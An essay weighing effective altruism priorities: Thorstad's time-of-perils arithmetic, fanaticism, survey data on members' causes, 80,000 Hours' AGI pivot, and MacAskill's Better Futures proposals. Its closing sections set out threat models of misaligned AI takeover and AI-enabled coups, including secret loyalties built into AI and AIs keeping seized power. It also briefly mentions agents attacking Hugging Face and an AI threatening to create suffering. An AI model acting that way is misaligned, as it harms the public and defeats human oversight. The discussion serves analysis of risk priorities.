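Suppose the risk falls from *r* to *s* after this century. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*, and the gain from the same action becomes *f* × *r* × *v*/*s*. If the risk is 20% now and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.0001, or 20 centuries. If the risk stays at 20%, the same reduction is worth 0.01 of a century. The action is therefore 2,000 times more valuable if the danger is temporary. In that case, a higher risk now also makes the action more valuable.

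The dangerous period also has to be short. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value, in centuries, of removing 10% of this century's risk when each dangerous century has a 20% risk.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
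| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect the danger to pass but finds none persuasive. Humanity might become wiser, but he sees no sign of improvement on the scale required. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord thinks cause very little of the risk, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have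 more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. His choice is understandable, but it leaves out the version of the argument that matters most to people who worry about AI.

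Many of them see superintelligence as a danger that humanity faces once. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the version of Thorstad's paper written for effective altruists, argues that if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe people out, a later one would find it much harder to do so, because it would face an equally capable opponent with a head start.

In another comment there, Shulman expects a surviving civilisation to become very safe, because cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a stable state like this, and that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain it won't.

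The arithmetic supports him on this point. An action worth 20 centuries if the risk is certain to fall to 0.01% is still worth about 10 if there is a 50% chance that the risk falls and a 50% chance that it stays at 20%. If the chance that it falls is only 1%, the action is worth about 0.2 centuries, which is 20 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20%.

This assumes that the present risk is the same in both kinds of world, and it may not be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous technology is easy to control, so that the risk is 2% this century and 0.01% in each later century, and a 50% chance that it is hard to control, so that the risk is 38% in every century. The average risk this century is still 20%, but the action is worth only about one century instead of ten, because most of the danger it removes is in worlds that will probably not last long anyway. Another commenter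 on Thorstad's post warned of this mistake.

It is also far from obvious that aligned superintelligence would make the world safe. An AI system that does what its developers intend could still help them fight a war, and several rival developers might each have one. Keeping the risk down to 0.01% per century would require an arrangement of people and machines that lasts about a million years on average before failing. Superintelligence might be able to build one, but we can learn little from existing institutions about how. Still, someone who thinks this outcome is at all likely has a good answer to Thorstad, unlike someone who expects powerful AI to keep producing new dangers.

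### Tiny probabilities

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so Thorstad's opponents don't have to show that the danger is probably temporary. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, applies similar reasoning to a future that could contain something like 10⁵² people living very good lives. If that figure has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives.

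Thorstad answers in *Epistemics* that people can't assign a claim a 1% probability just because it would be important if true. He invents a future in which somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis is much more plausible than that, but its strongest versions combine several large claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

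Thorstad also says that longtermists answer each objection by appealing to the same huge estimate of the future's value, without reducing it for what they have already conceded. If someone concedes a factor of 10⁸ for doubts about future population and 10⁹ for doubts about the time of perils, the estimate has already fallen by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Thorstad has further objections. Yetter-Chappell replies that Thorstad has misread him, and that he was explaining how expected value works and used the 1% only as an illustration for readers who found it reasonable.

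Both sides are partly right: a hypothesis shouldn't be ignored just because the case for it is inconclusive, but a made-up number isn't enough to justify a whole priority. The choice between nets and AI safety also depends less on the extreme estimates than it seems to. With Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, the estimated value of AI safety would have to be only about 2.4 times higher to match that of nets, and counting future people would close that gap if they numbered a few times the present population.

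Some people would refuse the bet even if they accepted every number. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good can outweigh any certain good. One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists thresholds suggested by the Marquis de Condorcet (about 1 in 100,000), the mathematician Émile Borel (about 1 in a million) and the philosopher Bradley Monton (5 in 10¹⁶).

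Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a 1 in a million risk of death. Society as a whole can affect the far future with better odds than that, but an individual donor can't. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, $5,000 has about a 1 in 20 billion chance, which is far below Borel's threshold but well above Monton's. The best answer is probably to judge the programme instead of the single donation, just as hardly anyone thinks it fanatical to vote in a national election despite the very small chance of deciding it.

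Another participant in Mathers's discussion quotes a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value. But he also concludes that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

### Risk aversion and cluelessness

Risk aversion can lead two donors to different choices even when the probabilities are too large to ignore. Suppose $1 million would either save 200 people from malaria or buy a 1 in 41 million chance of saving all 8.2 billion people from AI. Both options save 200 lives on average, but a donor who strongly dislikes the risk of achieving nothing will choose malaria.

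The best reply is that this donor is worrying about their own record. If a thousand donors could together fund a programme with a 1 in 41,000 chance of saving everyone, and each refuses because their own share would probably do nothing, the programme never happens. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out may reason in the opposite way. Extinction is among the worst outcomes, and money spent on preventing it is a form of insurance. (People who think some futures would be worse than extinction might want to insure against those first.)

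Others refuse because they don't know whether their money would help or do harm. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it is most serious for effects in the distant future. In Mathers's discussion, the economist Philip Trammell summarises a separate paper in which Thorstad develops this worry. Attempts to forecast more than 20 years ahead have a mixed record, good and bad long-run effects may cancel out as far as anyone can tell, and the best action may be one that nobody has thought of.

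Trammell thinks Greaves and MacAskill had already answered this. They need only one good way to spend a dollar on the far future, and they suggest funding groups that watch for dangerous asteroids and comets. If that funding does more than twice as much good in the long run as the top GiveWell charity does in the short run, a donor always has a long-term option that beats the best short-term one.

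Other participants object that asteroids are a special case. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path, and the asteroid doesn't react to being watched. The effects of AI safety work are much less predictable. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful and so speed up its development. Karnofsky feared in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's plan would backfire, and longtermists disagree about which kinds of AI work do harm.

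For someone who expects superintelligence within ten years, the most important effects would come soon, so general doubts about forecasting the next century matter less. Doubts about whether a particular project helps are still serious, but they are a reason to choose projects carefully. Giving to malaria charities doesn't avoid cluelessness either, because a child saved from malaria might grow up to be an AI researcher, and nobody can say whether that would be good.

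### Animals and other worldviews

All these sums count only humans. A donor who also counts animals may put AI safety lower without disagreeing about a single probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor can spend $5,000 either to save a child with 60 years to live or to improve 50,000 years of life for caged hens. If improving a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a human year, the hens gain the equivalent of 500 human years, and the donor should help them. If it is worth a ten-thousandth, they gain the equivalent of five, and the donor should save the child. Nobody knows how to measure what improving a hen's year is worth, and reasonable guesses can differ by a factor of a hundred.

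Vasco Grilo, another participant in Mathers's discussion, goes much further. He estimates that marine arthropods, which include shrimp and crabs, account for 99.99996% of the combined welfare of humans and marine arthropods. On that estimate, what happens to humans matters mainly because of what they do to other animals.

The best reply is that superintelligence will probably affect animals too. It could make meat without farms, or spread farming to other planets. Someone who cares mostly about animals may therefore have as much reason as anyone to influence AI, though they might care more about what it values than about whether humans survive. But this doesn't show that a dollar spent on AI would help animals more than a dollar spent getting hens out of cages.

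A donor who can't settle these questions can divide the money. Open Philanthropy has long given substantial amounts to the work that looks best under each of several sets of values and assumptions, a practice it calls worldview diversification. Alexander thinks people who fund causes other than existential risk mostly do so for a similar reason. He compares it to a moral parliament, in which each moral view a person finds plausible gets some of the seats, so no single view determines every choice.

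Without a rule such as dividing the budget among competing views, the view with the highest claimed stakes nearly always determines where the money goes. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that only present people matter, but gives the remaining 1% to a view on which AI safety is a million times better than malaria nets. If the donor simply multiplies probability by value, everything goes to AI safety. Dividing the budget prevents this, protects against mistakes, and lets the donor fund the best opportunities in several fields before returns fall.

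The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to set the shares. If the donor believes that a dollar does a thousand times more good in one field, every dollar sent elsewhere does a thousandth of the good it could have done, even if the split is called fair. Fixed shares also make the donor slow to respond to evidence. Someone who always gives AI a third of the budget will give it the same amount whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

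## How much of effective altruism AI should take up

Effective altruism as a whole has no budget to divide by a rule, as a donor can. Its split between AI and everything else comes from thousands of people choosing where to give and what to work on, and from a few organisations choosing whom to fund and what to recommend. Members have never agreed on what the split should be. Since 2025, the movement's main careers adviser has shifted its focus heavily towards AI.

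### What members say they want

The best evidence on members' views is the Effective Altruism Survey. About 1,850 people answered the questions about causes in the latest edition, from 2024. There was no 2025 edition and there seems to be nothing newer, so the answers predate most of the events that intensified this argument.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents gave AI risk and global health roughly equal ratings. They rated each cause separately, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority, so one person could name several top priorities.

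| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad areas. On average they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term work for humans, 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to anything else. (These averages add up to about 106%, so they are only a rough guide.)

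The survey doesn't show how much of the longtermist share people wanted for AI, because the category also covered other global catastrophic risks. For the same reason, someone who fears AI only because of the danger to people alive today might still have put it in that category. One reader asked why AI should count as longtermist when so many members expect it to matter within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly also tended to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most.

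People who rated AI highly were also more likely to be comfortable with interventions that have a low probability of a large impact, to be roughly neutral about risk, and to expect most future value to come from digital minds. They were less likely to think effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts.

AI and global health nearly tied overall, but respondents' priorities differed with their engagement in effective altruism. Those who considered themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* had described the same pattern in earlier data, and warned against concluding from the overall average that everyone was lukewarm about longtermism.

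Involvement might change people's minds, or people who don't care about AI might leave. There is some evidence that people change their minds. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the surveys, reported that 42% of respondents in 2019 had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Each group was nearly a quarter of all respondents. But a survey of members leaves out the people who left, so departures may matter just as much.

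In 2015 global poverty was clearly the favourite cause. Support for most causes rose until 2020 and has mostly fallen since, with climate change and mental health reaching their lowest ratings in 2024. Only AI and animal welfare have gained support since 2022, so AI may be crowding out other causes in members' opinions, but not animal welfare. Far fewer people took the survey in 2024 than in 2022, though, so part of the trend may reflect a change in who answered.

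In a LessWrong survey from around 2011, only 16.5% of respondents picked unfriendly AI as the most worrying existential risk, although 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences. One commenter thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute. Another said that if 83.5% had picked AI, people would have called it groupthink. Later surveys have asked how likely a global catastrophe is, but no recent one seems to have asked which catastrophe members fear most. The 2011 figure is far too old to show what rationalists think today.

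### What the organisations did

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its decision to focus on AGI in 2025 changed its work more than its opinions. It said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and that readers should expect no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. Its old articles would stay online but be promoted less. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar. Listing a job takes little time, whereas writing an article about farm animals takes time that someone could have spent writing about AI.

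Staff at 80,000 Hours judge work by how much it would help AI go well, even if the work isn't mainly about AI, so engineered pandemics still count where AI makes them more likely. The organization also doesn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. It admitted that its decision to focus on AI would leave other causes more neglected, called the decision a bet, and invited people to start advice services for fields such as nuclear security.

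*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) originally said companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%. This somewhat weakened the case for an emergency. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its own forecast and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which strengthened the case again, at least for people who trust that forecast.

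Some readers objected less to the decision than to how 80,000 Hours had made it. A newcomer wrote in *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified but that the lack of transparency and outside input was worrying. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make the site clearer about what its staff already believed. This is a good answer about transparency, since a neutral-looking careers site whose staff mostly favour one career would be misleading, but it doesn't do much to address the lack of outside input.

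A commenter, untanglerfish, asked for a public promise to return to a broad focus if AI disappoints, for example if investment falls below a stated amount or models fail a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours has said it will look for signs that the strategy is going wrong, but will need a fairly strong reason to change course. So far it has pushed back its expected date for AGI without changing the strategy. That isn't unreasonable, because AGI in 2033 would still be soon, but it shows why critics want the conditions written down in advance.

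The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen to stay open to many causes. In 2024 its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, committed it to a "principles-first" approach, which means spreading the movement's way of thinking and leaving people to work out which cause that thinking favours. But the centre still has to decide who speaks at its conferences and what its introductory courses teach, so it can't avoid favouring some causes over others.

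Open Philanthropy has more influence than either over where the money goes. By mid-2023, roughly 12% of all the money it had ever given had gone to AI safety, and far more had gone to global health. That figure is too old to show how it divides its money now. It also leaves out biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35% that survey respondents wanted for longtermist causes. Still, AI had taken up a much larger share of the movement's discussion than of its largest funder's spending.

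### The case for putting AI first

80,000 Hours argues for prioritizing AI now because AGI may arrive within ten years, which would leave people a short time to influence it before governments and companies settle the laws and norms. If AGI turns out to be far away, people can go back to working on malaria and factory farming, which will probably still be problems, but there may be no second chance if AGI comes soon and nobody has prepared.

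This argument is persuasive about AI, but its comparison with other causes isn't quite fair. Even if malaria can still be tackled in 2035, that would be too late to help a child who catches it this year.

Short timelines also affect choices within the other causes. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in any field consider favouring work that brings results sooner. Suppose one campaign would free 10 million hens from cages in the next five years and another would free 30 million after 2040. Normally the second would look three times as good. But if someone thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will have made the second campaign irrelevant by then, its expected benefit falls to 9 million hens, and the first is slightly better. So a person can take short timelines seriously and keep working on animals, though probably on a different project.

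### The case against

Global health and animal charities can show results in ways AI safety groups can't. Trials support the use of bed nets, and campaigners can count the companies that stop buying eggs from caged hens. Some people joined effective altruism because they distrusted charities that couldn't show they worked. To them, making AI the main cause looks like giving up the movement's original standard. Others answer that measurable work was only a means to doing the most good, and that some of the most important problems are hard to measure. Both views have a basis in the movement's history. Karnofsky moved from GiveWell's proven charities to AI without comparable proof.

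There is also a question of whether AI safety can use much more money. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, expects hundreds of people whose wealth comes from rising AI valuations to give billions of dollars between them. He sketches the movement as economists sketch an economy:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its members' work, and A is how well the movement uses both, which depends on its culture, institutions and knowledge. MacAskill thinks α, the exponent on K, is below 0.5 for work on existential risk, because such work depends more on people than on money. If α were 0.3, doubling the money alone would increase V by only about 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23, while doubling A would double V. He suspects that even this formula overstates the value of money, because it is hard to buy a substitute for people who understand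 the problem and share the movement's aims.

For an ordinary donor, this is a reason to look outside AI. If a donor thinks AI should get a third of the movement's money, and other donors already give it half, that donor should give only to other causes. The leaders who answered the Summit survey in February 2026 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI takeover, which is consistent with that area having more money than good projects to spend it on. But they wanted more spent on other AI work, such as preventing people from using AI to seize power. MacAskill also expects the shortage of people to ease as AI improves, because organisations will be able to buy AI labour for any role AI can fill.

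Critics also worry about losing members. A newcomer may care about poverty or animals first and become interested in AI years later, as many respondents to the 2019 survey did. *EA Survey cause prioritization* reports on an earlier edition that asked people whether they would still have got involved if the movement had done little on the causes they cared about at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, but almost a third thought they probably wouldn't. A movement that dealt only with AI might lose some of the people who would eventually have worked on it.

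The evidence that the emphasis on AI has put off existing members is weaker. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a survey from the winter of 2023–24 found that satisfaction with the movement had fallen, and some people complained of too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. This was about a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. That scandal could easily explain more of the decline than the emphasis on AI does.

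How much effective altruists focus on AI also affects their credibility. One reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement feared that if AI plateaued at an impressive but not transformative level, the all-in approach would damage the organisation's reputation for years. But people who claim to look for the world's most important problems would look worse if they had spotted this one early and then held back for fear of embarrassment.

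The objection to focusing on AI that I find hardest to dismiss is that the movement is most useful for comparing causes. A critic of the 80,000 Hours change warned that people who commit to one way of doing good may lose sight of the good they were after. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed there were some worrying signs of this, though she had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's usual priorities were best for the world. She wants more research comparing causes. She thinks it is hard to stay open to changing course while focusing enough to get anything done, and that this difficulty is fairly central to effective altruism.

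An alignment researcher can ignore malaria without losing much, but careers advisers who stop studying other causes also stop finding evidence that might show they chose wrongly. Other groups can do some of this research for them. For example, Rethink Priorities planned research for 2026 comparing opportunities in animal welfare, global health and longtermist work, partly because it expected many new large donors.

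### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025, MacAskill proposed that effective altruism help society through the arrival of AGI, including many problems that AI safety doesn't usually cover, while continuing its older work. He thinks the two options people usually argue over are both bad. Some people, especially those deep in AI safety, see effective altruism as a legacy movement that found the most important problem early and can now fade away. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

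His list includes what character AI systems should have, whether they have welfare or should have rights, how AI might be used to persuade people or seize power, and who should govern space. As rough figures, he suggests that at least 30% of the movement's teaching material cover causes other than AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health, and that perhaps half of its public debate online be about the transition to a world with AGI. He also suggests that about 15% of people work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more. He does not propose how to divide money.

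His main reason is neglectedness. AI safety now has its own institutions and training programmes, and some employers offer new technical researchers around $1 million a year, including equity. People who want to work on AI rights have almost no such route. He thinks that if ordinary ambition already brings people into technical safety, an effective altruist could often do more good in a field where it doesn't.

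He makes a similar point about students. At many universities, AI safety groups are replacing effective altruist ones. A typical member is about 20 and needs perhaps three years to become useful, so a student recruited in 2025 would start contributing to safety in 2028. If AGI arrives by then, that is too late to help with alignment. If it arrives later, the student might do more good on the newer problems, many of which will still matter after people have solved alignment or failed to. He concedes that an effective altruist group might miss out on the booming interest in AI safety, and he would prefer universities to have both kinds of group.

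MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but fears people use it as an excuse to keep the same list of causes. He thinks people who follow the principles should expect their priorities to change when the world does. He compares this to the start-up investor Y Combinator, which backs companies in any industry if they look profitable enough and has recently put most of its money into AI. On this view, the movement could spend most of its effort on AI and still be open to every cause. That seems right in principle, but the openness is useful only if someone keeps checking the alternatives.

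He also says that his first two arguments may look very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, because on that view almost nothing matters except preventing it. The newer fields also have room for only a few people so far, so he expects most of those interested to work on something else for now and move across when there are organisations to join, much as people did with AI takeover and biosecurity around 2014.

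### Replies to the proposal

A commenter called Nick liked the new ideas but thought MacAskill was judging the movement by how exciting its thinking was. Good work often continues for decades after the ideas behind it stop being new. Nick listed recent successes, including progress against factory farming, new charities with budgets in the millions, and the $310 million GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He also warned against moving people to the next cause too quickly, since they would lose skills and influence they had spent years building.

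Some of these examples measure money or attention rather than good done, but the point about abandoned skills is serious. MacAskill answered that his question was whether the movement was doing the most good, not just a lot of good. If the best causes are many times better than the average one, a movement can run excellent programmes and still lose much of its potential impact. He thinks movements tend to get stuck on their early ideas, and gave environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as an example.

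Another commenter, who had organised a university group, was angrier and said the movement overvalues thinkers and wealthy people, undervalues organisers, and gives members no clear way to hold anyone to account. The complaint went well beyond AI, but it is relevant to who decides how much of the movement AI takes up, because members can fill in a survey but have no vote on what the large organisations do.

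Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor who doesn't identify as an effective altruist, doubted that people could solve several of MacAskill's new problems in time without a decades-long pause. AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, and resisting AI persuasion may require progress on how to do philosophy. Dai worried that a movement built around these problems would fill with people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions. They would then be overconfident in those solutions, and it would be harder to agree on a pause.

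MacAskill replied that the aim should be to do as much good as possible, whether or not anyone could solve the problems completely. He thinks extra time has steeply diminishing returns, so stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year is at least as valuable as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and much easier.

Dai answered that success may require solving several problems at once. In Dai's formula, each problem has a 50% chance of being solved with no extra time, and every ten further units of time, say years, halve the chance of failure. For one problem, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75% and then to 88%, so the first ten years help twice as much as the next ten. If four such problems all need solving, the chance rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second ten years help slightly more than the first. The four-problem case assumes that the problems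 are independent, and shared causes of success would make the difference between the two cases smaller. Dai's worry about overconfidence doesn't depend on the formula.

One commenter, who works on several of the topics MacAskill listed, objected to the kind of people the proposal would attract. The commenter thought effective altruists tend to judge everything by its consequences for individuals, and might miss problems with cultures and institutions. The commenter wouldn't want to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers thought that way. MacAskill had argued that these fields particularly need the effective altruist mindset, so the two disagree about whether that mindset is an advantage.

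### Why rationalists argue less about this

Rationalists have argued about this much less, mainly because LessWrong never set out to divide a budget among causes. In 2009, Yudkowsky advised his readers not to fight over which cause was best. MIRI's donors knew they were paying for work on AI, and nobody expected MIRI to fund other causes, such as bed nets.

Most LessWrong readers also don't share a commitment to give effectively. In the site's 2023 survey, 28% of those who answered considered themselves effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. The median respondent who reported charitable giving had given $100 in the past year. A reader can think AI will probably kill everyone without ever having to decide what share of charitable money should go to other causes, such as animal welfare.

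When rationalists argue about AI's share, they usually argue about how much attention it gets. The same survey asked, on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy in AI alignment content. The average answer was 6.7, and about a fifth of respondents gave 4 or less. When people named the best and worst things about the site, AI content came up often on both lists. The survey's organiser ignores most of the AI posts. Effective altruists who want more work on global health can't solve their problem by ignoring AI, because money and careers that go to AI are no longer available for other causes.

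## Which dangers from AI should come first

Someone who wants to devote all their money and work to reducing the risks from AI still has to choose which dangers to prevent first. AI systems could take over against everyone's wishes, or a few people could use obedient AI to take over. Humanity could avoid both and still end up with a mediocre future, or one full of suffering. A precaution against one danger can make another worse, so people who agree that AI matters most can oppose each other's projects.

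### Misaligned takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares put misaligned takeover first. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to share out the benefits of AI, decide what rights AIs should have or resist a dictator. If people keep control of AI, they can at least try to correct other mistakes later. On this view, a would-be dictator is mostly dangerous in the same way as any other reckless developer, because his superintelligence won't obey him either.

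The argument for putting AI takeover first is convincing if takeover is nearly certain, but less so at lower probabilities. Some other mistakes might be just as permanent, such as letting a regime use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. The next dollar also doesn't always do the most good when spent on the worst danger. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects the wider world to put much more effort into survival than into subtler problems, because most people badly want not to die in the next ten years. He says the risk would be high only if the people running AI companies and advising governments failed badly at pursuing their own interests.

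Commenters replied that this could easily happen. One overconfident company might be enough, and others can continue even if a cautious developer stops. Somebody might also knowingly accept a large chance of death for a small chance of controlling a superintelligence. The commenters seem right that the risk can be high even if most people are sensible. But MacAskill's comparison still holds, because hardly anyone will pay to prevent a moral mistake thousands of years from now.

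### People using AI to seize power

If alignment works, AI systems will do what somebody wants, and that person may want to use them to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill also works. Most leaders who answered the 2026 Summit survey wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled coups.

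The forum summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people might refuse. AI that surpassed the best humans at weapons development, strategy and hacking could make their cooperation unnecessary. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies would not be immune.

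Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it against a country with nothing comparable. The last is more likely if takeoff is fast, because a lead of a few months would then be a much bigger advantage.

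A coup of this kind only works if the AI obeys the plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that if AIs could take over a country and then handed it to the person who had asked, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thought that an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to keep the power for themselves, since the plotter would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily use other people to check them. So someone who is pessimistic about alignment should expect many attempted coups to end in AI takeover. That is still a good reason to prevent coups, but it makes them look less like a problem separate from misalignment.

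People also disagree about whether a takeover by AI or by humans would be worse. Davidson compared AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy, and wrote that human takeover might be worse, partly because "today's AIs are really nice and ethical". The agents that attacked Hugging Face make that description harder to believe, although they showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone.

The choice of which danger to put first affects policy. Merging rival AI projects into one would reduce the pressure to race, which should help with alignment, but it would also give a few people exclusive access to the best systems. MacAskill worries that fear of misaligned AI could lead to this kind of centralisation.

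### Surviving without flourishing

MacAskill's larger worry is that humanity might avoid every catastrophe and still waste most of its potential. His argument in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses a simple model:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

*S* is the chance of surviving, which here means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment in the near term. *F*, for flourishing, is how good the future will be if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. Futures in which we don't survive count as having roughly zero value.

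Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

In general, guaranteeing survival would gain (1 − *S*) × *F*, and guaranteeing flourishing would gain *S* × (1 − *F*). These are equal when *S* = *F*, so someone who accepts MacAskill's 10% for *F* should think flourishing is the bigger problem unless they put the chance of survival below 10%. Soares does, because he puts the chance of ruin above 90%, and MacAskill agrees that his own argument fails for people with a very high p(doom). Christiano and Alexander, whose broadest estimates of disaster are under 50%, would need a different reason to reject MacAskill's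 argument.

They could say that 10% is far too low. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can live almost as they like, without war or environmental destruction and with very little animal suffering. This world might still miss most of what was possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than one solar system. If only conscious experience matters, people living rich and varied lives might be using resources that could have supported far more bliss. But filling a galaxy with blissful machines might also waste resources if friendship and achievement matter too.

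MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so that one serious flaw can ruin it. For example, ten factors at 80% each multiply to about 11%. Like multiplying the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe, this calculation assumes the factors are independent. But a society wise enough to get one of these questions right would probably do better on the others too. If 80% of societies got all ten completely right and the rest got them all completely wrong, each factor would average 80%, and so would the product.

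The low figure also depends on how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. If the best future is more than twice as good as some other future, then a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. They accept that, if they are right, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Refusing this gamble implies that the guaranteed future has at least 60% of the value of a near-best one. They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they argue that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy.

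MacAskill himself thinks tractability is the weakest part of the case. On his numbers, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk of near-term catastrophe, but nobody knows how to tell whether a project raises or lowers *F*. A blogger who finds much of the series persuasive gives an example in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*. A treaty on who owns other star systems might seem wise now but do harm if superintelligence would later have helped people write a better one.

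MacAskill answers that AI safety also looked intractable ten years earlier, until people worked on it. He wants to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make the biggest decisions slowly and thoughtfully. This requires fewer predictions than a blueprint for the ideal society, but it also brings his priorities closer to everyone else's, because extinction and dictatorship would both prevent people from making those decisions. Funders could also save some money until people know more. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending it on AI labour during the intelligence explosion.

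### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill's example treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. The blogger thinks this is a major mistake, because humanity could also create a future of negative value, which would be worse than extinction, for instance by spreading wildlife that suffers across the universe or ignoring the interests of digital minds. MacAskill says his series isn't opposed to work on "s-risks", which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, and that they might be the top priority on some values.

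Preventing AI from causing great suffering is the top priority for Brian Tomasik, an essayist who has written about suffering in animals and machines, and for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from AI. The group has worked on conflict between AI systems, since an AI might threaten to create suffering to get its way and then carry out the threat.

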